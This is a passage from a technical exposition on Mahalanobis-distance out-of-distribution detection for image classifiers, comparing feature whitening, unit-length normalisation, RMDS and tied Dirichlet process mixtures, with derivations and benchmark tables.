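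The total variance is 45 along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$ and 5 along $(1, -1)$. Whitening therefore gives $x'_1 = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{90}$ and $x'_2 = (x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{10}$, with covariances

$$\hat\Sigma_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The features are now uncorrelated over the whole dataset but still correlated within each class. The rotation gives $z_1 = (2x_2 - x_1)/\sqrt{45}$ and $z_2 = (2x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{45}$. It leaves the total covariance at the identity and makes the within-class covariance diagonal, with entries 0.2 and 1. The class means move to $(0.89, 0)$ and $(-0.89, 0)$. Since each feature has a total variance of 1, only 20% of the variance of $z_1$ lies within the classes, so $z_1$ separates them well. All of the variance of $z_2$ lies within the classes, so it does not separate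 them at all.

None of this affects a Mahalanobis distance. If an invertible matrix $A$ transforms the data, the mean becomes $A\mu$, the covariance becomes $A \Sigma A^\top$, and the matrices cancel:

$$(Ax - A\mu)^\top (A \Sigma A^\top)^{-1} (Ax - A\mu) = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu).$$

In the example, the points $(5, 7)$ and $(-1, 7)$ both differ from the class mean $(2, 4)$ by three units in each feature. Their squared distances are 1.2 and 10.8 from the class, and 2.0 and 6.8 under a single Gaussian for all the data. RMDS is the single-Gaussian value minus the class value, so the scores are 0.8 and −4.0, and the transformation does not change them.

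A diagonal model's distances do change under the transformation, because the model ignores the correlation between features. On the raw data it uses the variances 21 and 9 and puts both points at the same squared distance, $3^2/21 + 3^2/9 \approx 1.43$. The transformed features are uncorrelated, so the model gives the correct squared distances of 1.2 and 10.8.

The rescaling in step 3 ensures that the within-class and total covariances are both diagonal after the rotation that follows. A diagonal mixture needs both because its prior predictive density also treats the class means as independent across dimensions. Rotating the raw features into the eigenvectors of $\hat\Sigma$ would make the within-class covariance diagonal but could leave correlations in the total covariance. After whitening, the total covariance is the identity, which no rotation changes. Without the rotation, the rescaling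 would make no difference to a diagonal model, since every variance would adjust to the new units.

Real classes do not all have the same covariance. The rotation makes the average covariance diagonal, but each class keeps some correlations of its own.

### When the transformation helps

Linderman and colleagues compared raw features with whitened and rotated ones on three datasets. The table gives near-OOD AUROC in percent. The full model has a complete covariance matrix for every class. The coupled diagonal model extends the diagonal model with a scale factor that raises or lowers all the variances of a class together.

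| Raw → transformed | ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMDS | 79.98 → 80.03 | 89.83 → 89.83 | 80.17 → 80.17 |
| Full | 70.48 → 70.66 | 90.41 → 90.63 | 79.89 → 79.22 |
| Diagonal | 79.17 → 80.60 | 90.00 → 89.14 | 77.91 → 79.22 |
| Coupled diagonal | 79.48 → 80.98 | 90.06 → 88.30 | 79.28 → 78.05 |

In exact arithmetic the full model would not change either, because its prior comes from the data and transforms with them. Its shifts of up to 0.7 points must come from dropped directions, rounding, or the fitting algorithm stopping at slightly different values. The two diagonal models gain about 1.5 points on ImageNet, clearly more than those shifts. The gain is mostly limited to near OOD. On far OOD the coupled diagonal model rises only from 90.49 to 90.72, and on Textures it falls from 87.19 to 86.02.

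Principal component analysis (PCA), which rotates the features into the eigenvectors of the total covariance, does not bring the same near-OOD gain. With PCA, the diagonal model scores 78.75 on ImageNet near OOD and the coupled model 79.19, both slightly below their results on raw features. The correlations that need removing are therefore those within classes.

On CIFAR-10 the transformation lowers the scores of both diagonal models by more than the variation between the three training runs, probably because the dataset has few classes. The means of $K$ classes differ in at most $K - 1$ independent directions, so with ten classes and 512 features, at least 503 whitened directions have no variation between classes, unless step 2 has dropped some of them. The within-class variance in all of these directions is exactly 1, and any rotation among them fits the average covariance equally well,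 so the procedure replaces the network's own features with arbitrary mixtures of those features. ImageNet has more classes than features, so its directions can be better defined. On CIFAR-100, which lies between the two, the transformation helps the diagonal model but harms the coupled one.

The main comparison in the paper used transformed features for the softmax baselines too, and the ablation shows that this lowered their scores. On ImageNet near OOD, the transformation lowers MSP from 78.26 to 75.80, and a version that divides the logits by 1,000 before the softmax from 79.98 to 77.29. A linear classifier can represent the same functions on either set of features, so the drop must come from how it was trained. When the better baseline uses raw features, the coupled diagonal model's lead over it shrinks from 3.7 points to 1.0. On far OOD, the softmax on raw features beats the mixture,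 91.95 to 90.72.

### Tests for Gaussian classes

Linderman and colleagues take the good ImageNet results of Mahalanobis-type detectors as a sign that the Gaussian assumption is reasonable, though they add that there is no guarantee. These results are weak evidence, since a detector can rank inputs well with a poor density model. Müller and Hein checked the features directly, separating the MDS's assumption that each class is Gaussian from its assumption that all classes have the same covariance.

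The simplest check uses the lengths of the feature vectors. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the squared length has mean and variance

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{D} (\lambda_i + \mu_i^2), \qquad \mathrm{Var}\,\|x\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{D} (2\lambda_i^2 + 4\lambda_i \mu_i^2),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the component of the mean along the $i$-th eigenvector. With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45. About 95% of the lengths then fall between 30.6 and 33.4. In high dimensions a Gaussian cloud is therefore a thin shell, and a class with widely varying lengths is unlikely to be Gaussian.

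The shell is thicker when a few directions hold most of the variance, as they often do in real networks. Müller and Hein therefore drew samples from the Gaussians fitted for the MDS and compared their lengths with those of the real features. For SwinV2-B, a 1,024-feature vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the real lengths had heavy tails and varied much more than the simulated ones, both within and between classes. But for a ViT-B-16 trained with "augreg", a carefully tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation, the real lengths were close to the simulated ones.

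A quantile plot checks whether the features look Gaussian along one direction at a time. After subtracting the class mean from each training vector, one projects the results onto the chosen direction, divides them by their standard deviation, and plots the sorted values against those expected from a standard normal distribution. Gaussian data give a straight diagonal line. Among ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, a normal distribution would put about one value more than five standard deviations from the mean, so a few dozen such values would show a heavy tail. SwinV2-B and another transformer, DeiT3, departed strongly from the line in all three directions tested, while the augreg ViT stayed close to it.

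These plots pool all the classes, so heavy tails could come from the individual classes or from differences in variance between them. Suppose every class is exactly Gaussian, but half have variance 0.5 and half have variance 1.5. The pooled values have mean variance 1 and a kurtosis (a measure of tail weight) of 3.75, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. A mixture with a separate covariance for each class could describe such data perfectly. Plotting each class separately would distinguish the two explanations.

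To test for equal covariances, Müller and Hein compare the variance of each class with the pooled variance along random directions. For class $k$ with covariance $\hat\Sigma_k$, they define

$$A_k = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2} (\hat\Sigma_k - \hat\Sigma)\, \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_u\big[(u^\top A_k u)^2\big] = \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(A_k^2) + \mathrm{tr}(A_k)^2}{D(D+2)},$$

where $u$ is a random direction and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The expression is the average squared relative difference between the class variance and the pooled one, and the reported score averages it over all classes. SwinV2-B scores 0.26, so a typical class variance differs from the pooled variance by about 51%. The augreg ViT scores 0.05, or about 22%. With about 1,280 images per class, sampling error alone would give a score near 0.002 for Gaussian classes with equal covariances. So even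 the best-behaved network in the comparison does not have a truly shared covariance.

The score mainly detects differences between classes in overall variance. A class with 50% more variance than average in every direction scores 0.25. A class with 50% more in half of 1,024 directions and 50% less in the other half scores only 0.0005, because the differences nearly cancel along a random direction. A low score therefore doesn't show that the classes have the same shape.

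### Scaling features to unit length

These departures affect detection. On SwinV2-B, the detector systematically scored inputs with short feature vectors as ID, whether or not they were. Müller and Hein demonstrated this by rescaling the features of OOD images but not those of ID images. The detector accepted none of the OOD images as ID when their feature lengths were doubled, and all of them when the lengths were halved or reduced further, down to zero. It treated the region around the origin as ID even though no class was centred there. Images of a single colour tend to produce short feature vectors, which helps explain why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes miss these apparently easy cases.

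Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its Euclidean length before estimating the class means and the covariance, and does the same to each test vector. For example, the vectors $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$ both become $(0.6, 0.8)$. Unlike whitening, this step is nonlinear and changes the MDS and RMDS.

Normalisation reduced the variance deviation for SwinV2-B from 0.26 to 0.12 and moved the quantile plots closer to the diagonal. It also spread the rejected ID images more evenly over the classes. At the 95% threshold, they came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 after it. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so rejecting 5% of them at random would affect about 923 classes. Normalisation therefore removes only part of the imbalance.

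Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet models. SwinV2-B classifies ImageNet more accurately than the augreg ViT (87.1% against 84.5%), but with the plain MDS its FPR95 on NINCO was 58.2%, against 31.3% for the ViT. Normalisation lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 to 31.3% as well. Averaged over all 44 models and five OOD datasets, normalisation reduced FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% for the MDS and from 41.8% to 38.9% for RMDS. On 17 kinds of synthetic noise and simple patterns, the plain MDS had an FPR95 of at least 10% on 10 with SwinV2-B and on 14 with a ViT pretrained on images and captions. Normalisation brought it below 10% on all 17 with both networks.

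The result tables also contain clear exceptions. The next one gives FPR95 in percent before and after normalisation, so lower is better.

| Model | MDS, all five datasets | MDS, near OOD | MDS, far OOD | RMDS, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, augreg | 25.7 → 28.3 | 44.6 → 49.0 | 13.0 → 14.5 | 19.1 → 19.3 |
| ViT-L-16, augreg | 21.0 → 23.9 | 36.4 → 41.9 | 10.7 → 11.8 | 15.8 → 15.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5 → 52.0 | 75.5 → 65.4 | 32.2 → 43.0 | 61.2 → 75.7 |
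| ResNet-101 | 45.9 → 43.5 | 73.1 → 58.7 | 27.7 → 33.4 | 50.8 → 71.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 44.4 → 38.3 | 71.3 → 55.5 | 26.5 → 26.9 | 45.9 → 68.7 |

The two augreg ViTs, both pretrained on ImageNet-21K, already had features of nearly constant length, so normalisation corrected little and discarded whatever useful information the lengths contained. Whether the lengths are nearly constant depends on how the network was fine-tuned. Another ViT-B-16, "augreg2", was fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights with different settings. It was slightly more accurate, but its variance deviation was 0.14 instead of 0.05, and normalisation cut its NINCO FPR95 from 69.8% to 45.9%.

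For the ResNets, by contrast, normalisation improves near-OOD detection but worsens far-OOD detection, by 14 to 23 points with RMDS. Averaging over all five datasets can hide these opposing effects, as it does for MDS on ResNet-101.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, normalisation cut the FPR95 of MDS from 69.5% to 46.2%. But RMDS got slightly worse on four of the five standard classifiers tested, and its average FPR95 rose from 33.9% to 35.0%. Because RMDS is a difference between two distances, it may already cancel some of the effect of vector length, which would leave less for normalisation to fix.

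### Which feature geometry suits a Mahalanobis detector

A fixed rule helps most networks but harms some, so it is useful to know what distinguishes them. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) looked for properties of the ID features that predict how well a Mahalanobis detector will perform. The best predictor combined two geometric quantities, while classification accuracy was unreliable.

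The local intrinsic dimensionality $m$ is the number of directions in which the data spread out around a typical point. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point quadruples the number of neighbours, so $m = 2$ however many features describe the sheet. Janiak and colleagues estimate $m$ from the distances to each point's 50 nearest neighbours. The slope $s$ of the within-class spectrum measures how quickly the variance within classes falls from the largest direction to the smallest. A steep slope means that a few directions hold most of that variance.

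The product $m|s|$ correlated with FPR95 across models and versions of the Mahalanobis score, and detection was better when the product was lower. Janiak and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.85 in absolute value in their conference slides. The association is strong, but it was measured only on vision networks with ImageNet as the ID dataset.

They then made normalisation adjustable by replacing each feature vector $x$ with

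$$\phi_\beta(x) = \frac{x}{\|x\|^\beta}.$$

The new length is $\|x\|^{1-\beta}$. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the features unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ gives Mahalanobis++. When $\beta = 0.5$, vectors of lengths 4 and 16 get lengths 2 and 4, so the ratio of their lengths shrinks from 4 to 2. A negative $\beta$ exaggerates differences in length, and a value above 1 reverses the order of the lengths. The best exponent varied widely between networks and between OOD datasets.

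Because a detector cannot use OOD data to choose $\beta$, Janiak and colleagues compute $m|s|$ on held-out training features for values of $\beta$ between −2 and 2. They choose the value at the most pronounced turning point inside this range, which is a maximum for many networks and a minimum for others. Choosing a maximum is hard to reconcile with their comparison between networks, where a lower $m|s|$ was always better. They acknowledge that the pattern between networks need not hold within a single network, and they link the turning points to how much the scores of ID inputs vary. The selection rule is best treated as empirical.

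Selecting the exponent gives only a small gain over fixed normalisation to unit length. Across 12 transformer networks and five OOD datasets, the MDS had an average FPR95 of 37.2% on raw features, 36.0% at unit length and 35.3% with the selected exponent. For RMDS, the figures were 37.2%, 36.1% and 35.8%. Most of the 0.7-point gain for the MDS comes from two ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K, where scaling to unit length had raised FPR95 by about three points and the selected exponent brought it back down. The average gain over the other ten networks is about 0.2 points, and on one of them, EVA02, the selected exponent was 1.3 points worse than unit length. The rule is useful mainly because it can avoid normalising features when normalisation would harm detection.

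### What carries over to other mixtures

All the normalisation results above are for detectors with one covariance for all classes. They should apply most directly to a Dirichlet process mixture with a tied covariance, whose scores closely follow those of RMDS, so the smaller RMDS gains are a better guide than the MDS gains. Linderman and colleagues did not scale their features to unit length. Their ImageNet network is a ViT-B-16 trained with the DeiT method, and Müller and Hein note that plain MDS had performed poorly on DeiT models in earlier work. Among Müller and Hein's 44 models, the nearest equivalent is a DeiT3 of the same size trained only on ImageNet-1K, for which normalisation improved the RMDS result from 48.3% to 45.0%. Normalisation would probably help the tied mixture on such features too.

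A mixture with a separate covariance for each class allows class variances to differ, and unequal variances are the main reason to use one. Normalising the features may therefore remove differences that the model could have used. This is clearest in the coupled diagonal model, whose scale factor describes the same differences in overall size that scaling features to unit length reduces. Because normalisation and separate covariances partly address the same problem, combining them is unlikely to give the sum of their separate gains.

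Heavy tails within a class remain a problem for all these models, and separate covariances could make it worse. A class with a few very long feature vectors gets a large estimated variance, so the model accepts OOD inputs over a wide region, whereas a pooled covariance spreads the effect over all classes. Checking feature lengths and quantiles for each class is therefore more useful here than checking the pooled plots.

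When the two kinds of preparation are combined, scaling to unit length should come before whitening and rotation, because changing the lengths afterwards would make the covariances non-diagonal. The cutoff for dropping directions should also be rechecked. Vectors of length 1 have a total variance of at most 1, so with 768 features the average variance per direction is at most 0.0013, and a cutoff of $10^{-7}$ chosen for raw features may remove directions that still carry information. Janiak and colleagues found that one ViT detected OOD images best when the score used mainly its low-variance directions.

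## One covariance shared by all classes

The rule for a new input requires a density for each known class and one for a class not yet seen. In the simplest Gaussian model, which Linderman and colleagues call the tied model, all classes share one covariance matrix and differ only in their means. The tied model's score is almost identical to the relative Mahalanobis distance score (RMDS), which other researchers had proposed earlier without a Dirichlet process. The agreement is closer than the published proof accounts for, and the reason for it also shows which parts of a feature vector do not affect RMDS.

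### The tied model

The model draws each class mean from one Gaussian, and each feature vector from another Gaussian centred on its class mean:

$$\mu_k \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_0, B), \qquad x \mid y = k \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance within every class, and $B$ describes how the class means scatter around the overall mean $\mu_0$. Linderman and colleagues estimate all three from the training data and then treat them as known, so only the class means remain uncertain. If class $k$ has $N_k$ training points with average $\bar{x}_k$, the posterior for its mean is $\mathcal{N}(\mu'_k, \Sigma'_k)$, where

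$$\Sigma'_k = \big(B^{-1} + N_k \Sigma^{-1}\big)^{-1}, \qquad \mu'_k = \Sigma'_k \big(B^{-1} \mu_0 + N_k \Sigma^{-1} \bar{x}_k\big).$$

Averaging over this uncertainty gives the two predictive densities:

$$p(x \mid \mathcal{D}_k) = \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu'_k,\, \Sigma + \Sigma'_k), \qquad p_0(x) = \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_0,\, \Sigma + B).$$

The earlier one-dimensional example was a tied model with $\Sigma = 1$ and $B = 4$.

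In whitened and rotated features, $\Sigma$ is diagonal. If $B$ is diagonal too, the model splits into $D$ separate one-dimensional problems. Write $s_i$ for the within-class variance along direction $i$, $b_i$ for the prior variance of the class means and $\bar{z}_{ki}$ for the class average. The densities along that direction are

$$\mathcal{N}\!\left(z_i \,\Big|\, \frac{N_k b_i}{N_k b_i + s_i}\, \bar{z}_{ki},\; s_i + \frac{s_i b_i}{N_k b_i + s_i}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{N}(z_i \mid 0,\, s_i + b_i).$$

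Neither formula contains the inverse of $B$, so both still work when $b_i = 0$, which means that the model allows no difference between class means along direction $i$. Both densities are then $\mathcal{N}(0, s_i)$, so their ratio is 1 and the direction has no effect on the score.

Speaker verification researchers use the same model, which they call probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), to decide whether a new recording comes from a speaker for whom the system already has a few recordings. In *A Study on Decoupled Probabilistic Linear Discriminant Analysis*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) write the PLDA score as the posterior predictive density divided by the prior predictive density, the same ratio that the DPMM score sums over classes. According to *Remarks on Optimal Scores for Speaker Recognition* (2020), this ratio minimises the expected loss from errors if the model describes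 the data correctly.

Real speaker vectors, like many image features, have heavier tails than the model assumes. When Wang and colleagues scaled the vectors to unit length, the PLDA error rate fell in 11 of 12 comparisons and stayed the same in the other. This is some evidence that normalising image features would help a tied mixture too.

### The relative Mahalanobis distance

RMDS comes from Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. Some of them had previously found that the density under a deep generative model can be a poor OOD score, and that dividing it by the density under a "background" model helps. They applied the same idea to MDS, using a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data as the background. Let $\hat\mu_0$ and $\hat\Sigma_0$ be the mean and covariance of all the data, and $\hat\Sigma$ the pooled within-class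 covariance. Write $\mathrm{MD}_k(x)$ for the squared Mahalanobis distance from $x$ to the mean of class $k$, measured with $\hat\Sigma$, and $\mathrm{MD}_0(x)$ for the squared distance to the overall mean, measured with $\hat\Sigma_0$. The score is

$$S_{\mathrm{RMDS}}(x) = \max_k \big[\mathrm{MD}_0(x) - \mathrm{MD}_k(x)\big] = S_{\mathrm{MDS}}(x) + \mathrm{MD}_0(x).$$

The last step holds because $\mathrm{MD}_0$ is the same for every class. RMDS therefore picks the same nearest class as MDS and has the same classification accuracy. The only change is that distance from the centre of all the data now counts as evidence that an input is in-distribution.

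Each term is also a log density ratio, up to a constant. If $g_k$ is the Gaussian density with the mean of class $k$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$, and $g_0$ is the density of the background Gaussian, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{MD}_0(x) - \mathrm{MD}_k(x) - d\,\big] = \log \frac{g_k(x)}{g_0(x)}, \qquad d = \log \frac{|\hat\Sigma|}{|\hat\Sigma_0|}.$$

The tied model has a ratio of the same form. Its numerator differs slightly because it allows for uncertainty about the class mean, and its denominator has covariance $\Sigma + B$ instead of $\hat\Sigma_0$.

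### The published proof

Proposition 4.2 of Linderman and colleagues makes the comparison precise. It assumes equally large classes, a shared covariance, and data with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. It also sets the prior covariance of the class means to the covariance of all the data, $B = \hat\Sigma_0$. The key quantity is $\kappa$, the largest eigenvalue of $\hat\Sigma_0^{-1/2} \hat\Sigma\, \hat\Sigma_0^{-1/2}$. To find it, one could measure the fraction of the variance that lies within classes along every possible direction and take the largest. For any $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ above zero, if $\kappa$ is small enough and the classes are large enough, then with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$

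$$\Big|\, S_{\mathrm{DPMM}}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S_{\mathrm{RMDS}}(x) - d\,\big] \Big| < \delta + \log K.$$

The proof compares the two log density ratios for a single class. Four terms together bound twice the difference between them.

| Where the two ratios differ | Size of the term |
|---|---|
| Determinant of the background covariance | at most $D\kappa$ |
| Distance from the overall mean | at most $\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}\, \mathrm{MD}_0(x)$ |
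| Determinant of the class covariance | at most $D/N_k$ |
| Distance from the class mean | shrinks as $N_k$ grows |

The $\log K$ has a different origin. RMDS keeps only the largest of the class ratios, whereas the DPMM score adds them all up. Writing $\lambda_k$ for the log density ratio of class $k$, equally large classes give

$$\max_k \lambda_k - \log K \;\le\; S_{\mathrm{DPMM}}(x) \;\le\; \max_k \lambda_k.$$

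The score is close to the lower limit when one class fits much better than the rest, and it reaches the upper limit when all classes fit equally well. Linderman and colleagues instead say the gap appears only when classes are nearly tied, because their proof leaves out the class weights of $1/K$. Omitting the weights shifts every score by $\log K$ and does not change the ranking. The gap can still affect the ranking because it varies between inputs, by up to 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

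An input that fits two dog breeds equally well scores $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ higher under the DPMM than one that fits a single breed just as well. Linderman and colleagues regard this as an advantage, which is reasonable because uncertainty about the breed is not evidence that the animal is outside the training classes. The effect is probably small for most inputs. *MahaVar* (2026) reports that the distances from an input to the class means have a sharp minimum, so one class usually dominates the sum.

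In the two-feature example from the previous section, the whitened and rotated features have class means $(0.89, 0)$ and $(-0.89, 0)$ and within-class variances 0.2 and 1. Suppose each class has 50 training points and $B$ is the covariance of the two class means, with diagonal entries 0.8 and 0. The points $(5, 7)$ and $(-1, 7)$ have RMDS values of 0.8 and −4.0. Since $d = \log 0.2 \approx -1.61$, the values of $(\mathrm{RMDS} - d)/2$ are 1.20 and −1.20. The log ratios of the nearest class under the tied model are close to these, at 1.19 and −1.15. The DPMM scores, 0.50 and −1.84, are lower than the log ratios by almost exactly $\log 2$ because the other class contributes almost nothing.

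### Why the scores agree when the assumption fails

The example does not satisfy the proposition's main condition. Along its second direction the class means are equal, so all of the variance lies within the classes and $\kappa = 1$, the largest possible value. Real features have the same problem, as a standard decomposition shows:

$$\hat\Sigma_0 = \hat\Sigma + \hat{B}, \qquad \hat{B} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{N_k}{N} (\hat\mu_k - \hat\mu_0)(\hat\mu_k - \hat\mu_0)^\top.$$

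The matrix $\hat B$ is the between-class covariance. The $K$ class means differ in at most $K - 1$ directions, so when $K \le D$, $\hat B$ is zero in some directions. In those directions, $\kappa$ is exactly 1. There are 503 such directions on CIFAR-10 and at least 413 on CIFAR-100.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 768 features, so the count alone does not rule out a small $\kappa$. But keeping the first error term below 0.1 requires $\kappa < 0.00013$, so within-class variance must be less than 0.013% of the total in every direction. That is implausible, because the Mahalanobis classifier misclassifies a fifth of the test images using these features. The assumption $B = \hat\Sigma_0$ also holds only if the within-class covariance is negligible, because the total covariance includes it and the covariance of the class means does not.

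When $\kappa = 1$, the bound is too loose to be useful. On CIFAR-10 the first error term would be at least $503 \log 2 \approx 349$. This term is constant, so it would not change the ranking, but the second term varies with the input. The second term includes half the sum of $z_i^2$ over the 503 directions, which has a standard deviation of about 16 for Gaussian features.

The two scores nevertheless agree on CIFAR because Linderman and colleagues chose a different prior there, setting $B$ to the covariance of the class means, $\hat B$. The prior predictive covariance is then $\hat\Sigma + \hat B = \hat\Sigma_0$, and the prior predictive density is exactly the background Gaussian of RMDS, so the first two error terms vanish for any $\kappa$. The other two are small because they come only from directions in which the class means differ, at most nine for CIFAR-10, and each class mean is estimated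 from 5,000 images. The scores then differ mainly because one takes a maximum over classes and the other a smooth sum.

The results fit this explanation. On whitened and rotated CIFAR-10 features, the tied model and RMDS both have AUROCs of 89.83 on near OOD and 92.42 on far OOD, and they match on each of the six OOD datasets. On CIFAR-100, with 500 images per class, their AUROCs differ by at most 0.01 on any dataset.

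On raw CIFAR-10 features the scores do differ, with the tied model at 89.47 on near OOD and 93.19 on far OOD, and RMDS at 89.83 and 92.23. In exact arithmetic the linear transformation would not change the scores of the tied model, RMDS or MDS, yet it raises the near-OOD AUROC of MDS from 84.28 to 85.41. The likely cause is the inversion of a nearly singular covariance matrix. The printed formulas for the tied model also need the inverse of $B$, which does not exist when $B$ has rank nine.

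### One model with three priors

For ImageNet, Linderman and colleagues set $B$ to the covariance of all the data, as in the proposition. The prior predictive covariance is then $\hat\Sigma_0 + \hat\Sigma$, which includes the within-class variance twice. The tied model no longer matches RMDS, and its near-OOD AUROC is 79.28, between 78.97 for MDS and 80.03 for RMDS.

Whitened and rotated features show why it falls between them. With enough data per class, twice the log density ratio for class $k$ is, up to a constant,

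$$\sum_{i=1}^{D} \left[ \frac{z_i^2}{s_i + b_i} - \frac{(z_i - \bar{z}_{ki})^2}{s_i} \right].$$

The second fraction is the MDS penalty for being far from the class mean, and the first fraction offsets part of it. For a large deviation along direction $i$, the remaining share of the penalty is $b_i / (s_i + b_i)$, which depends on how far class means spread under the prior.

| Prior variance of class means, $b_i$ | $s_i = 0.2$ | $s_i = 0.5$ | $s_i = 1$ |
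|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - s_i$ (between-class covariance, RMDS) | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 (total covariance, as used on ImageNet) | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| unlimited (MDS) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

MDS and RMDS are therefore two versions of the tied model, except that they use a maximum instead of a sum. MDS assumes that a new class mean could be anywhere, while RMDS assumes that new class means spread only as far as the known ones and in the same directions. The total covariance lies between these extremes.

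Linderman and colleagues report that using the total covariance improved the tied model's performance on ImageNet. This is hard to reconcile with the algebra on near OOD, where the between-class covariance should have given a result close to the better RMDS figure, unless the smooth sum makes a large difference with a thousand classes. On far OOD, the tied model scores slightly higher, at 92.70 compared with 92.59 for RMDS and 92.57 for MDS. They also plot the tied score against RMDS for the ImageNet datasets and find a very high correlation. The scores can correlate this highly over their whole range and still differ by 0.75 points in AUROC, because AUROC depends on the order of inputs near the boundary.

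### Directions that cancel

If the class means do not differ along a direction, then $s_i = 1$, every $\bar{z}_{ki}$ is zero, and the direction contributes $z_i^2 - z_i^2 = 0$ to RMDS. On CIFAR-10, RMDS therefore depends on at most nine of the 512 directions, and an input can lie arbitrarily far from the training data along the other 503 without changing its score.

In the two-feature example, the points $(451, 230)$ and $(5, 7)$ have the same RMDS, 0.8. The squared distance from the nearest class is about 10,036 for $(451, 230)$ and 1.2 for $(5, 7)$, but the squared distance from the overall mean is also larger for $(451, 230)$, by the same amount.

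The tied model with $B = \hat B$ treats such points in the same way. The known class means don't differ along these directions, so under the model the mean of a new class wouldn't either. An extreme value there is therefore as improbable under a new class as under an old one, and is not evidence for either. But the zeros in $\hat B$ arise because there are only ten classes, and ten means cannot show how an eleventh would vary in the other 503 directions. If the prior allowed a variance of only 0.1 in those directions, the score would keep 9% of the MDS penalty.

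Ren and colleagues designed their score to remove such directions because they can obscure the useful ones. They simulated two classes with 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The class means were −1 and 1 on the first feature and zero on the rest. The OOD inputs differed only in their means on the first feature, which were −3 and 3. These means are eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds about 64 to the squared distance. But the squared distance of an ID input averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, nearly all of it from the 1,023 uninformative features. MDS reached an AUROC of only 83.13%, while RMDS, which cancels those features, reached 100%.

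The simulation's result reverses if the OOD inputs are distributed like the ID inputs on the first feature but lie 20 standard deviations away on the second. Their squared distances then rise by about 400, so MDS would detect practically all of them. RMDS would do no better than guessing, because the second feature cancels out of its score.

### What RMDS gains and loses

The OOD inputs determine which version of the simulation is closer to real data. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as near OOD, Ren and colleagues split the Mahalanobis distance into contributions from the eigenvectors of the within-class covariance. The OOD images were clearly further away along the 120 eigenvectors with the largest variance, but no further away along the rest. A hundred class means can differ along at most 99 directions, which is close to 120, though the two sets of directions are not the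 same. RMDS raised the AUROC from 74.98% to 81.08%. Keeping only the top eigenvectors worked almost as well, with a best result of 79.72% using the first 76, but finding this cutoff required trying every possible value on OOD data.

Kamoi and Kobayashi's *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) had found the opposite pattern on far OOD. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and took the principal components of its 512 features. A classifier using only the first nine components was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512. With only components 10 to 512, it was 20.5% accurate, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Yet those 503 components were enough to detect house numbers from SVHN. The distance from the overall mean, computed from them without class labels, had an AUROC of 93.94%, compared with 93.92% for the ordinary MDS on all components. When they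 split the MDS by within-class components, the first nine gave 88.09% and the rest 94.05%. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that MDS works mainly through information of little use for classification, rather than by measuring the classifier's confidence, as its inventors had suggested.

The label-free distance in their experiment is $\mathrm{MD}_0$, the same quantity that RMDS removes from the MDS penalty. One paper can recommend $\mathrm{MD}_0$ as a standalone detector while the other removes it, because the signal is strong on some OOD data and weak on others. Ren and colleagues tested $\mathrm{MD}_0$ alone on near OOD. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 52.88%, so removing it mostly removes noise. With the datasets swapped, its AUROC was 83.81%, and RMDS improved on MDS by only about one point, from 88.49% to 89.71%.

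The benefit of RMDS also depends on how the network was trained. For a vision transformer pretrained on other images and not fine-tuned, RMDS raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 67.19% with MDS to 79.91%. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, MDS reached 94.42% and RMDS 93.09%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes most features informative about the class, which leaves less noise for RMDS to cancel.

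*WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence of what the cancelled directions can contribute. It whitens the features with the within-class covariance and splits the space into two parts. The first part contains the directions that best separate the classes, and its score is the distance to the nearest class mean. The second contains the remaining directions, and its score is the distance to the overall mean. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, the method assigns 1,000 directions to the first part. Since a thousand class means differ in at most 999 directions, the second part should consist almost entirely of directions that RMDS ignores.

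On six OOD datasets for ImageNet, the second part alone had an average AUROC of 86.56%, almost the same as the 86.64% of MDS on all features. It did better than the first part on Textures, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O, and worse on iNaturalist and two scene datasets. A weighted sum of both parts reached 87.23%. Keeping the extra information this way means choosing a weight, which RMDS does not require. Chen and colleagues used 5 for the ResNet and 1 for a vision transformer.

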